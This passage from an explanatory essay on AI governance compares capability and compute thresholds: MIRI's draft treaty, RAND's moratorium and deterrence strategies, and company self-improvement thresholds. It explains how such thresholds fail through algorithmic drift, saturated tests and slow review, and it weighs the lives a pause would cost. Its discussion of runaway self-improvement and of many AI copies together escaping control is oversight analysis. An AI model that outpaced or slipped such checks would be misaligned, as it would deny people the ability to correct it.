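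The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted an international agreement aimed at AI capable of destroying humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability, so the draft uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and have an international body monitor smaller ones.

Thresholds also appear in a September 2026 paper by the research organisation RAND on US strategy for an uncertain path to superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*). Two of the paper's seven possible strategies involve halting development. In a "moratorium", countries would agree to a verifiable global halt above specified thresholds. In "deterrence", the United States would stop its own development above a threshold and use its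 power to prevent other countries from going further, destroying their AI programmes if necessary. Either threshold could be a level of ability or an amount of computing power.

RAND doesn't recommend committing to any of the seven yet. It wants the United States to keep its options open by investing now in ways to monitor AI and computing power at home and abroad, in technology for verifying agreements, and in officials who understand the subject. If a government waited until it wanted a moratorium to make these investments, it would have no way to enforce one.

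| Threshold | Comparison group | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | A research scientist, or the pace of progress in 2024 | Once AI has the ability, or after months of faster progress | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Anthropic: full substitution | All of its researchers and research engineers | Once AI could replace them | Anthropic |
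| Anthropic: doubled progress | Earlier progress without much help from AI | Before or after progress doubles | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Historical rates of progress | After progress accelerates, with earlier alerts | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Any team at Google that works on improving AI | Once AI could replace the team, with earlier alerts | Google DeepMind |
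| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans, individually or together | Before development | Not stated |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Humans in general | Before release | Department of Energy |
| Draft international agreement | Humanity as a whole, with compute as a stand-in | Before training | An international body |
| RAND's moratorium | Depends on the threshold chosen | Before development passes the threshold | The countries that agree to it |

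### Ability or a stand-in

A limit on ability is close to what people are worried about, but nobody knows exactly what an AI will be able to do until after it is trained, so a company that wants to obey the limit can't be sure whether its next training run is legal. A limit on computing power solves that problem, because engineers can calculate in advance how many operations a run will use, and inspectors can count chips.

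Current laws single out models for attention by their training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

The weakness of a compute limit is that it stays the same while algorithms improve. Suppose that a law bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After three years, a run at the limit produces a system with

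3 × 3 × 3 = 27

times the effective compute of the strongest system that was legal at first. On Greenblatt's guess that each tenfold gain adds 1.2 standard deviations, the system would be about 1.7 standard deviations more capable. To hold effective compute steady, legislators would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²⁴.

The drift gets much faster if AI speeds up research. If algorithms make two years' progress in one, they improve ninefold a year instead of threefold:

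| Years after the law | Effective compute at the limit, normal progress | Effective compute at the limit, doubled progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 |

So a fixed limit becomes outdated fastest when people most need it. The draft international agreement tries to address this by also restricting research into better algorithms, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a new idea than a building full of chips.

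American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s. The government set a threshold for high-performance computers at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and ordinary computers soon approached it. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* describes how officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade while the controls became less and less effective. That threshold had to rise to avoid covering harmless computers, whereas a limit on AI training would have to fall to keep covering dangerous systems. Lowering a limit is politically harder because each change would ban something that had been legal.

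Another possible stand-in is the share of research that AI does. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

This is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90% and 100 when it does 99%. A small mistake in measuring the share can therefore hide a large difference in speed. The share also depends on what counts as the work. If AI takes over all of last year's tasks and researchers move on to new ones, its share of this year's tasks may not rise.

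A rule can combine the two kinds of threshold by using compute to decide which systems a regulator examines, and tests of ability to decide what happens next. California's law already works partly like this, since it covers companies based on how much compute they use and requires the largest to publish how they test for dangerous abilities. A combined rule can set a low compute limit, because a harmless system that exceeds it only has to undergo tests, but the rule still depends on those tests being good.

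### How thresholds fail

A jagged system may never formally qualify. An AI that can do 99 of the 100 kinds of work in a research laboratory can't "fully substitute" for the staff, but it could make research many times faster. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but Anthropic decided the next day that the model had met its threshold, because Anthropic's policy also counts faster progress. The Statement on Superintelligence has no such alternative criterion, so an AI that could outwit every government but was poor at a dozen ordinary jobs might fall outside it.

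Tests can also become too easy. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company decided whether a model had crossed the threshold mainly by surveying 16 staff. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

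One response is to treat a system as potentially dangerous until evidence rules that out. When OpenAI assessed cyber abilities in 2026, it treated them as possibly Critical because it couldn't rule that out. Under this standard, a test that has become too easy leads to more caution, rather than less as it would if the rules required proof of danger. The drawback is that companies will sometimes delay harmless systems.

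Review can also be too slow. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. METR's finding that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold came out 113 days later. In Davidson and Houlden's middle case, software initially doubles in about 11 days once AI takes over AI research. At that rate, it would double about ten times in 113 days, and the company would have replaced the reviewed system several times before the review came out.

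Finally, whoever wrote a threshold can change it. Anthropic first set one for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, and defined the lower part as the ability to fully automate entry-level research. It rewrote the threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

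The July change shows why the wording matters. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that effective compute would grow by a factor of only 3 a year without AI, but with AI it keeps growing at the old rate, a factor of 9. AI then produces in one year the progress that would otherwise take two. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so the AI doesn't meet the threshold under the new wording. Anthropic argues that such a trend might just continue, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable, but an AI's level under this rule then depends partly on how hard the remaining research is.

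In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or work round a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He still wants them to keep to thresholds that seem wrong in a particular case, because a commitment that applies only when the company agrees with it adds little to the company's own judgement.

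### Stopping at slightly superhuman AI

The most ambitious use of a threshold would be to allow slightly superhuman AI but nothing far beyond it. Such AI could already do a great deal of good, and large organisations could still resist it if it went wrong. Pausing at that level would give people time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. The plan makes most sense if most of the risk comes from vastly superhuman AI.

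Keeping AI below the vastly superhuman level would be hard, though, because a limit on each system doesn't limit how many copies run, and enough copies working together could be vastly superhuman. The limit would therefore have to cover the computing power for running AI as well as for training it, or restrict how many copies can work together.

Better algorithms would also make the line harder to enforce over time. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the compute needed for a given system falls a hundredfold in just over four years. A training run that now takes 10²⁶ operations would then take 10²⁴. More organisations could afford such a run, and it would need fewer chips, which would make it easier to hide.

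Rivals may not stop either. RAND lists five uncertainties that should guide the choice of strategy, including how close the danger is, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme. If countries can't cooperate but one of them can suppress the others, restraint would require coercion. If neither is possible, a country that stops alone gives up its lead without preventing others from building the dangerous system. A conditional promise avoids part of this problem. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable AI can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their safety measures, delaying its own models if necessary. But this works only if companies can verify each other's safety.

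Stopping would also mean giving up benefits, and the cost could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If vastly superhuman AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, and nothing less could, each year of delay would cost 6 million lives. For comparison, reducing the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point would save

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

lives on average. On these figures, a one-year pause is worth it if it lowers that chance by more than 0.075 percentage points, but a pause that lowers it by one point in total has cost more lives than it saved after about 13 years. The sum leaves out future generations, whose interests could favour either safety or speed, and it probably overstates the cost of waiting, because slightly superhuman AI could prevent some of the same deaths and new treatments would still need trials. It makes a much better case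 for a pause that ends when safety research stops making progress than for a permanent ban.
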